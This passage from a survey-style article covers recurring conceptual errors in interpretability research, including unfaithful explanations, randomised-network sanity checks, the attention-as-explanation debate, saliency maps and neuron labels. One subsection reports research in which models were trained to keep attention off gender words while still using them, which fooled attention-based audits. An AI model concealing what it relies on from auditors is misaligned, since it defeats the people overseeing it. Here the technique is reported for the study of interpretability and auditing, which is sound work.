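# Recurring conceptual errors in interpretability research and how they spread

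## What interpretability claims assert and how they can be wrong

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Developers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that its behaviour depends on. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, nobody can look up why a network flags one X-ray and passes another, so researchers have to work it out by measuring the trained network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard for success: people understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

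Most published claims are narrower. A paper may assert that a certain word mattered to a decision, that a layer holds a piece of information, or that one component carries out one step of a computation. Each of these claims needs different evidence. The recurring errors in the field mostly come from collecting evidence for one claim and then asserting another.

### Networks and the evidence about them

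Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the layer before and transforms it into a new list. An activation is the list that one layer computes for one input, and researchers treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector, usually in a layer that applies a nonlinear function (such as replacing negative values with zero) to each coordinate separately. A direction is any unit vector in the space, whether it lies along one neuron's axis or combines thousands of neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that a text is in French, and many researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction.

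Whether neurons deserve special attention depends on the layer. If the layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, the neuron axes differ from all other directions, and the space has a privileged basis. Even then, a neuron may be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts, rather than monosemantic, responding to one. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles to each other.

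The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer adds two terms to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position alone and contains neurons in the strict sense. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that no operation in the residual stream itself singles out the axes, so one could rotate the coordinates and preserve the computation. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head, one of several working in parallel, computes for position *t* a weighted average Σ *a*(*t*,*s*)·*v*(*s*) over the positions *s* that it can draw on. The head derives the vector *v*(*s*)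 from position *s*, and the attention weights *a*(*t*,*s*) are shares that add up to one.

Researchers base most claims about such systems on five kinds of evidence, including input heat maps, top-activating examples and probes. An input heat map, also called a saliency or attribution map, scores each pixel or word by its influence on the output, often using the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that part of the input changes. Top-activating examples are the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron or direction; a researcher looks through them and names what they have in common. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations.

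Interventions change a model's computation to see how the output changes. A researcher may set a component to zero (ablation) or replace part of one run's activations with those from another run (activation patching). Researchers usually use such experiments to support claims about a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they credit with a behaviour. A learned dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection.

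### Conceptual errors and other mistakes

Suppose a group reports that a language model uses grammatical number to choose its verbs, because a probe reads "singular" or "plural" from layer 5 with 95% accuracy. If the group's script paired sentences with the wrong labels, that is a coding bug, and correcting the script fixes it. If the group tried two hundred combinations of layers and settings and published the best one, that is a statistical error with well-known remedies. But even if the code is correct and the result replicates, the conclusion does not follow, because the probe's accuracy shows only that the information can be read from layer 5, not that the model uses it to choose verbs. This is a conceptual error, and collecting more data will not fix it.

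Disputes about the word "explanation" belong in a different category. Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that the job is to find it. Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the system, and some statisticians would treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a function, with no causal content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, sides with the pragmatists, but realists can accept its point that anyone who wants the one true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates. People on any side can make the error in the verb example, and it is an error under all of these positions.

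### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches the model's computation and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many authors in language processing conflated the two, and they described a case where this could do harm. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

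An explanation can help users without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, so its usefulness is not a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance improves. Jacovi and Goldberg would also exclude human ratings from any test of faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. They rule out comparison with human-written correct answers too, since a faithful account of a mistaken prediction should look mistaken.

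The remaining tests of faithfulness are indirect. One common approach assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. Another erases the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes, which assumes that words contribute independently. Neither assumption holds in general. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that almost any method would fail somewhere if researchers looked for counterexamples, and they proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, for a given model, task and range of inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary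 across tasks and models.

### The dead salmon

A standard analysis can find an effect where none exists, and the best-known demonstration comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested each voxel, a small cube of the scanned volume, for a difference in signal between the photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the usual threshold of *p* < 0.001, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

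Applying a threshold of one in a thousand 8,064 times to pure noise yields about eight hits on average, and the hits tend to clump because the noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel survived, even at much laxer thresholds. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 made such a correction, compared with 9 of 42 at one conference poster session.

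According to *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), many people wrongly cite the study as proof that brain scanning is unreliable, when its message was only that researchers should correct for multiple tests. Taylor and colleagues blame the study's single figure, which shows the highlighted voxels before correction. The study reports only in the text that no voxels remained after correction.

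### Four failure modes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* transfers the name to neural networks: a dead salmon is what researchers have when they run a full analysis on a system that they know contains no relevant mechanism, and still get an explanation. The paper then asks what can go wrong in general, and for this it treats an explanation *e* as a simplified stand-in for the network, one that answers a chosen set of questions *q* about it. A question might be "what is the output if this neuron is forced to zero?" The quality of the explanation is its average error,

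*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(the network's answer, the answer from *e*),

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. Four failure modes follow.

Estimation error means that the data give a poor estimate of *L*, because there were too few examples, the random seed was unlucky, or a correction was missing, as in the salmon study. A probe that answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 29 of 50 test sentences scores 58%, but random guessing would score at least that high about one time in six.

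Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, a toy network might output 1 when exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise, with all four combinations equally common. If the explanation has to be a weighted sum of the two words plus a constant, the best fit gives each word a weight of zero and predicts one half every time. A heat map of these weights is blank, even though the two words fully determine the output. More data cannot help, because the problem is the form of the explanation.

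Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes it as the deepest of the four problems. In the paper's example, an input *X* is 0 or 1, two internal nodes *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is *A* OR *B*. To find the circuit, a researcher ablates everything outside a candidate and checks whether the output still equals *X*. The candidates {*A*}, {*B*} and {*A*, *B*} all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves {*A*} and {*B*} tied, and no rule that treats the two nodes equally can choose between them, because swapping them changes nothing in the network.

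Intervening on *A* and *B* does separate the explanations. If we force *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the real network outputs 1. The explanation {*B*} leaves out *A*, so it wrongly predicts 0. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out {*A*} in the same way, which leaves only {*A*, *B*}. The researcher knew where to intervene in this example, but in a large network with many redundant routes, finding the interventions that separate the explanations is an unsolved problem.

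The last failure mode is a mismatch between the claim and the estimand, which is the quantity a study estimates. For example, the group may have estimated the verb-choosing probe's accuracy well, but that accuracy measures how well information about grammatical number can be read from the model, while the group concluded that the model uses it. To support that conclusion, the group would have to alter the information and see whether the verbs changed.

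Mismatch is the plainest kind of conceptual error. Non-identifiability becomes a conceptual error when a researcher finds one circuit that fits and presents it as the only one. The original dead salmon fMRI result was instead an estimation error, which a standard correction removes, so in that respect the comparison makes interpretability's problems look easier to fix than they are.

### The randomised-network test

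A dead fish works as a control because whatever the analysis finds in it cannot be a response to the photographs. For a neural network, the equivalent control is a copy of the same architecture with random weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their test applies a method to the trained network and to the random copy, with the same input, and compares the two explanations. Everything the network learned is in its weights, so if the explanation stays much the same when the weights change, it did not depend on what the network learned, and nobody can use it to debug the model. Adebayo and colleagues compared such methods to an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture. An edge detector uses no network, yet its outline of a bird can look like a sensible account of why a classifier labeled the picture "bird".

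Several kinds of interpretability methods have produced plausible results on randomised models, much as an fMRI analysis once found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Some widely used saliency methods gave similar maps after the model's weights were randomised, probes have predicted sentiment from a randomised copy of the language model BERT, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have produced apparently interpretable features from transformers with random weights.

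Researchers can also make the comparison numerically. They score the explanation of the trained network, score the explanations that the same method gives for *B* random copies, and count the number *k* of copies that do at least as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* then computes *p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1). If four of 100 copies do at least as well, *p* is 5/101, or just under 0.05. Researchers also have to decide what to randomise. Scrambling every weight tests whether training mattered at all, whereas scrambling only the later layers and keeping the learned input vectors tests whether those layers add anything to what the input vectors contain.

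The test can reject an explanation but cannot confirm one. A method that prints random noise generated from the network's weights would pass, because new weights give new noise, but it would explain nothing. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) makes this point with attribution maps that carry no information but easily score well. The test also doesn't help with the two-node network above. The circuit {*A*} would outperform random copies that no longer pass *X* through to the output, but it would still be one of three equally good answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the removal of such artefacts "a low bar".

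Failing the test is not always conclusive either. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a blank background, the digit is the only thing a heat map could reasonably highlight, so trained and random networks may produce similar maps even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and supported it with an experiment. They joined pairs of photographs into single images in which only one of the two photographs determined the correct label. On these images, a method that had failed the original test gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. They still held that an explanation must depend on the model, but concluded that this requirement may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

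*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets a stricter standard for methods that put activations into words. It counts a check only if the check could have refuted the explanation. In practice, this means using the explanation to predict what the model would do under changed conditions, then intervening on the model to test those predictions.

The errors in the sections below all follow the same pattern. Researchers measure something real and infer a claim about the network from it, but the inference fails at an identifiable step. Critics then devise a test that exposes the failure, and defenders of the practice reply, sometimes successfully. Describing each error in that order separates the sound part of the original finding from the part that must be discarded.

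## Reading attention weights and saliency maps as explanations

Attention weights are easy to mistake for explanations because the model already computes them and they are simple to display. A head produces one weight for each token, and many tutorials and the viewer BertViz display these weights as shading over the words. Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative and the darkest word is "waste". The network did compute a large weight at that position, but this does not establish that the classifier chose the label because of that word. That conclusion rests on two unsafe assumptions: that a large weight means a large contribution, and that the vector at that position stands for the word printed there.

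### A weight is only half of a contribution

For position *t*, an attention head computes a weighted sum to which each position *s* contributes the vector *a*(*t*,*s*)·*v*(*s*), where *a*(*t*,*s*) is the attention weight and *v*(*s*) is the value vector. The length of this contribution is the attention weight multiplied by the length of *v*(*s*), but an attention heat map shows only the weight.

Suppose an attention head draws on two positions. The first has weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.01, so it contributes a vector of length 0.009. The second has weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 10, so it contributes one of length 1.0. A heat map of the attention weights shades the first position nine times as heavily, although the second contributes a vector over a hundred times as long.

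Something similar happens in BERT. Earlier researchers had noticed that its heads put very large weights on the separator, a token that marks the end of each text segment, and that changing these weights barely affected the predictions. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through a BERT model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and recorded the weights and the lengths of the value vectors after the head's output matrix had transformed them. For separators, the rank correlation between the two was −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors, which kept their product small.

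For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and in a typical head the lengths varied by about 22% around their mean, so the two-position example is an extreme case. But rarer words tended to have longer vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector's length and only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore discounts common words in a way that a map of the weights cannot show. Kobayashi and colleagues also extracted more accurate word alignments from a German-to-English translation model when they took the lengths into account.

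Multiplying by the length doesn't fully fix the inference. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and later layers may not use what the head adds. The product measures how much a position contributes to one head's output, which can differ from how much it affects the model's answer.

Different sets of attention weights can also produce exactly the same output. For example, suppose the value vectors at three positions are just the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2, although the first set emphasises the middle position and the second emphasises the outer two. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that this happens in general once a text is long enough. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so fixing a head's output imposes 64 equations on the weights, and requiring the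 weights to sum to one adds another. A text of 66 tokens or more has more weights than equations, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same output.

The network computes only one of these sets for a given text, so BERT's weights are not arbitrary, but the proof means that later layers would receive the same input whichever set the head used. Brunner and colleagues therefore split the weights into a part that affects the output, which they called effective attention, and a part that cancels out. In BERT's middle layers, the peak on the separator fell in the part that cancels out, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring lengths.

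### Each position mixes many words

The second assumption was that the vector at a position represents the word at that position. This holds at the input, but every attention layer moves information between positions. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT by calculating how sensitive each internal vector was to each input token, then converting the sensitivities into shares of the total influence on that vector. After the first layer, the median share of the token at the vector's own position was 30.6%. It fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

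So when a head in layer 11 gives a weight of 0.8 to the position of "waste", it draws on a vector that mixes information from several tokens, and the word itself may account for about a tenth of the influence. The weight applies to the whole vector, but the picture shows it as shading on the word.

However, a vector can retain the identity of its word even when most of its content comes from elsewhere. Using a linear map and a search for the nearest match in the same sentence, Brunner and colleagues identified 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's vectors. That result gives some support to labeling positions with words, but it doesn't show what information a head got from a position.

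### Changing the weights and watching the prediction

Most of the debate about attention as explanation concerned an older and simpler design than BERT. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text models built on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text forwards and backwards and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and the prediction depends on the average. They trained these models on seven classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes, as well as on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

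Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should broadly agree with other measures of a word's importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. Rankings based on deleting one word at a time agreed with attention about as poorly.

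When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processed each word separately, the average agreement between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Both models used the same kind of attention layer, so the most likely cause of the lower agreement is that the LSTM mixes information across words before attention is applied.

Their other argument came from testing whether the model would have predicted something else if it had attended to different words. They kept the trained network fixed and shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times. The prediction often hardly changed, even where one word had held a large share of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights close to the maximum possible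 distance from the originals.

Jain and Wallace give the example of a negative film review in which the model's attention fell on "waste". An alternative set of weights emphasized "was" and produced essentially the same prediction. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible, so showing a reader the first heat map is misleading. Discharge notes that the model flagged for diabetes were an exception. A few words in them were close to conclusive, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

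Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, gave attention an easier test. They asked only whether the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer correctly, regardless of what information those inputs already contained from other words. Using topic and review-rating classifiers on four datasets, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

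Removing the largest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, so the weights carry some information about importance. But in the vast majority of texts, removing the largest weight left the predicted class unchanged. Serrano and Smith then removed weights one after another, from the top of a ranking down, until the class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In all 16 models whose vectors mixed neighbouring words, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In some models, the class didn't change until most of the attended words had been removed.

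The amount of mixing mattered here too. Decisions changed sooner in models that mixed only nearby words than in recurrent ones, and soonest in models with no mixing, where attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, a milder claim than Jain and Wallace's title.

### Models trained to hide what they use

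An auditor might look at attention to check that a hiring model ignores gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that a developer could defeat this check by training the model to keep attention away from chosen words while still using them. In one task, models had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender helped to predict the answer. An ordinary LSTM put 50.3% of its attention on gender words and reached 96.4% accuracy, while a manipulated version put less than 0.01% there and reached 96.7%.

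A model without access to the gender words scored 93.3% on this task, so these figures leave some doubt about how much the manipulated model used those words. A second task removes the doubt. Its label was the gender of a biography's subject, which the researchers had assigned from the pronouns alone. The LSTM model scored 63.3% without the pronouns, while the manipulated model scored 100% with almost no attention on them.

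Pruthi and colleagues found that the models did this in two ways, both familiar from the arithmetic above. The LSTM copied the pronouns' information into neighbouring positions before applying attention, so it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly when the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero. A simpler model, which did not mix information between positions before attention, fell to about 50% under the same treatment. It had given the pronouns much longer vectors, so even a tiny weight made a large contribution.

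The manipulation sometimes reduced accuracy. On a sentiment task in which the hidden words were the whole review, the two smaller models became less accurate, while BERT's accuracy stayed above 90%.

Three graduate students who didn't know about the project then judged biographies with the attention highlighted. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary model's attention, and none when they saw the manipulated model's. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. There were only three judges, but they agreed almost perfectly. The results don't imply that ordinary training produces such deception, but they show that an auditor who has only the attention weights can't tell whether a model that appears to ignore gender actually does.

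### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, answered Jain and Wallace within months. They found the comparison with gradients convincing but disputed the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so they could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one number, the prediction. Finding alternatives under those conditions is unsurprising and does not show that any trained model would produce them.

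Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own and ran them on the same kind of LSTM classifier. The first replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrains the model. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, went from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. On the diabetes dataset, it dropped from 0.775 to 0.706. Shuffling the learned weights proves little if a model does just as well with equal ones, so Wiegreffe and Pinter set both news datasets aside.

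Next they retrained the model with eight different random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary from the seed alone. The weights were stable on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews. They varied widely on discharge notes for patients without diabetes, so the adversarial differences there are less impressive. A sceptic could take the same result as a reason to distrust the weights, although the retrained models may also differ in which inputs they use.

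For the third test, they imposed fixed weights on a simpler network that processed each word separately, and measured how well it could learn the task with them. The F1 scores were as follows:

| Weights imposed on the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
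| Weights from the LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and on three of the four datasets it performed much worse with the adversarial weights. So the LSTM's attention picks out words that help predict the label. But these results don't show whether the LSTM itself relied on those words, because the scores come from a different network.

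The adversarial weights in the table came from the fourth test, which fixed the flaw in the original search. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible, rather than choosing weights separately for each text. On all four datasets, they obtained models with clearly different attention and F1 scores similar to the originals. The differences in attention were smaller than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested, except on SST, where they could be increased with little effect on how well the predictions matched. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that these results should worry anyone who uses attention to find the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

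### Must an explanation be unique?

By this point the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Both had found very different attention weights that led to nearly the same predictions, but they disagreed about what this implied. Jain and Wallace treated the alternative weights as competing explanations, of which at most one could be right. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers *an* explanation, and that finding a second explanation does not make the first false.

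A review that contains both "dreadful" and "boring" shows why the reply is persuasive. If either word is enough for a negative label, attention can move from one to the other without changing the prediction, and both words are still good reasons for it. Jain and Wallace had allowed for this possibility, but they thought a model with several sufficient reasons should highlight all of them.

The example with "was" is different, because hardly anyone would accept that word as a reason for a negative label. But in an LSTM, the vector at "was" can contain information from the rest of the review, so the alternative weights may draw on the same evidence at another position. In that case, the non-uniqueness of attention can be acceptable because the evidence is redundant, but it is still a mistake to label the position with its word.

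How much uniqueness matters depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to give readers a plausible rationale can accept several, and should ask readers to judge them. But claiming that the model made a prediction because it attended to certain words requires ruling out the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter granted that demanding exclusivity makes sense under this stricter definition of explanation. The same problem arises in the two-node network above, where several circuits fit equally well until an intervention distinguishes them.

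Later work narrowed both positions. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method failed to produce different attention weights for question answering and sentence inference, so their result may not extend beyond classification. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) compares original and adversarial weights after removing the part that cancels out. The remaining weights were close when the predictions were close, so some of the alternatives that looked very different apparently differed mainly in ways that had no effect.

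### Input saliency as the alternative

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought that the debate had overlooked the obvious question of why anyone should use attention as an explanation when input saliency methods already exist. Most people who present attention as an explanation want to tell a model developer which input words mattered for a prediction, and saliency methods are designed for that purpose. They usually follow the whole path from the words to the output, while an attention weight describes one point in the middle of the computation. Attention isn't much more convenient, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

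These methods measure different things, and Bastings and Filippova recommend distinguishing sensitivity from saliency in the narrow sense. Suppose a model computes 3*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂, with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 10. The gradients are 3 and 0.1, so the output is far more sensitive to *x*₁, but all of the output comes from *x*₂. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the correct contributions, 0 and 1.

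Gradients can also vanish when a function levels off. If the output equals *x* up to 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero even though the output depends on *x*. Integrated gradients handles this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. From a baseline of 0, the average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. Occlusion methods instead remove a word and measure how the output changes. But removing a word may produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output can change for that reason alone.

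Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that saliency scores for separate words are a very limited explanation. In "not bad", both words may score highly, but a reader can't tell from the scores that "not" reversed the meaning of "bad". They also noted that some saliency methods had proved unreliable, and image researchers had already found that a few of them could fail badly.

### Where the attention debate stands

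Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, reviewed the papers that followed from the 2019 exchange. They found that much of the disagreement came from groups that worked on different tasks and architectures and did not cite one another. Much of the case against attention comes from classifying single texts, for example by sentiment, where attention often adds little and changing it has little effect. In translation and other tasks that relate two texts, changing the learned weights damages performance, and attention agrees better with other measures of importance.

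The review also weakens one argument that both sides had accepted. Neely and colleagues compared several explanation methods, including LIME and variants of SHAP, and found only slight agreement among them. When the methods agree so little, attention's poor match with any one of them is weak evidence against it. Jain and Wallace never treated gradients as the ground truth. But their gradient and deletion scores generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, which is still some evidence against attention as an explanation in the models they tested.

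Bibal and colleagues consider supervised attention a promising remedy. Developers train the attention weights to match the words that people mark as important. This can improve accuracy, and readers like the results, but it is a doubtful way to make attention faithful. Pruthi and colleagues had shown that a developer can train attention to look acceptable while the model goes on using other words, and matching human choices does not prevent this. Bibal and colleagues also favour effective attention, which at least removes the part of the weights that has no influence on the output.

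In 2024, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate over attention as explanation. The dispute over uniqueness continues as part of a more general problem, non-identifiability, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raised for the whole field in 2025. How to validate faithfulness was still an open problem in 2026, so there is no agreed test of whether attention weights are faithful explanations.

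Researchers disagree less about the practical lesson, which is that a heat map on its own is a reason to start an investigation. Attention weights are part of the computation, so studying them is a reasonable way to learn what a head does. Despite their criticism, Bastings and Filippova defend research into the role of attention, such as work that identifies heads with distinct functions. Suppose a researcher suspects that a head copies a name from earlier in a text. The hypothesis predicts a large weight on the name's position, so it's worth checking for one. The researcher must then find out what the value vector at that position carries, and whether altering it changes the model's answer. Within a circuit tested in this way, the attention pattern is one piece of evidence about where information moves.

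### Saliency maps and the randomisation tests

Saliency maps of photographs are easy to misread in a similar way. If a classifier labels a photograph "bird" and the map shows the bird's outline, viewers readily conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, although an edge detector would draw much the same outline.

In their randomised-network test of such maps, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. They measured similarity by the rank order of the pixels and by two measures of visual structure, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) explains. For a second test, they trained one network on correctly labelled images and another on the same images with the labels shuffled. The second network cannot have learned what a bird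 looks like, so a method that reflects what a network learned should produce different maps for the two networks.

Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer to give a coarse map of regions. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces clean, attractive pictures. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows that these pictures stay much the same even after every layer is given random weights, and describes the method as essentially an edge detector. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM-style map, so it has the same fault.

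Other methods gave a mixed result, in which visual inspection and pixel rankings led to different conclusions. When researchers multiply gradients by the input, the outline of the bird remains visible throughout the randomisation because the multiplication carries the structure of the photograph into the map. A pixel with the value zero, for example, gets a score of zero whatever the network's weights are. The order of the remaining pixels can change completely while the picture still looks like a bird, so somebody who judges the map by eye will miss the change. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image, passes, although its map turns into something like a noisy edge drawing rather than pure noise.

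Yona and Greenfeld frame their objection to the test in causal terms. Researchers want to know how much the map for a given image depends on whether the network is trained or random. But the training task is a confounder because it influences both the images and what the network learns, so a method can fail on one task without being insensitive to the network in general. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to rule out methods based on natural tasks alone, so they used the joined photographs described above.

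Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly change when all the network's weights are randomised, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* still treats it as a failed method. That judgement holds up better than researchers' continued use of a pass as confirmation that a method works, because uninformative maps can pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer test to saliency maps from HiT, an image classifier. The maps changed a great deal after randomisation, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The change supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the network's weights. To find out whether HiT used the highlighted regions, its developers would have to alter those regions and check whether the classification changed as the maps predicted.

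## Treating one neuron as one concept

A researcher who labels a neuron a song title detector usually has good evidence only that the sentences that activate it most strongly in one dataset are about songs. But the label covers all of the neuron's activity, including the weaker activations that nobody inspected, and it suggests that the network depends on this neuron to process song titles.

### From the neuron doctrine to labelled units

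The habit comes from neuroscience, where the neuron doctrine was the dominant view for about a century. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) summarises the doctrine as the idea that one understands a nervous system by working out what its individual neurons respond to and what part they play in larger circuits. The doctrine had successes. Researchers found cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving patches, such as flies, then cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and later cells that respond to faces. Some cells seemed to respond to one person, and the best known of these fired for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

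People who studied artificial networks adopted both the method and the vocabulary. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, trace the practice of measuring a unit's "selectivity", its preference for one kind of input, directly to neuroscience. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers first inspected image classifiers and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. Others examined the neurons of recurrent text models by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

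Labelling later became more systematic. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure that compares the image regions that activate a unit with regions people have marked for 1,198 visual concepts. It names the unit after the concept with the largest overlap. Some concept always has the largest overlap, so the procedure will name every unit unless the researcher also sets a minimum overlap.

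The opposite view is at least as old as these methods. Barez and colleagues point out that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and others were already discussing how a network can spread one concept across many units. Researchers who looked at the examples that activated neurons most also kept finding polysemantic neurons. Black and colleagues show one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Superposition is one possible cause, but the blog post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways a neuron could be polysemantic without it.

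### Labelling from the strongest activations

Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, often only the top ten or twenty from a large collection of text or images. If these share a theme, such as the names of months, the researcher calls the neuron "the month neuron" without having seen the inputs that activate it less strongly.

In an invented example, a neuron fires (has an activation above zero) on 10,000 tokens of a corpus. Its 100 strongest activations are all on names of months, so a researcher labels it "months". But months account for only 1,500 of the firings, or 15%. The other 8,500 are on surnames, prices and fragments of code. If the researcher had drawn 100 firings at random, about 15 would have been on months, and the researcher would not have proposed the label.

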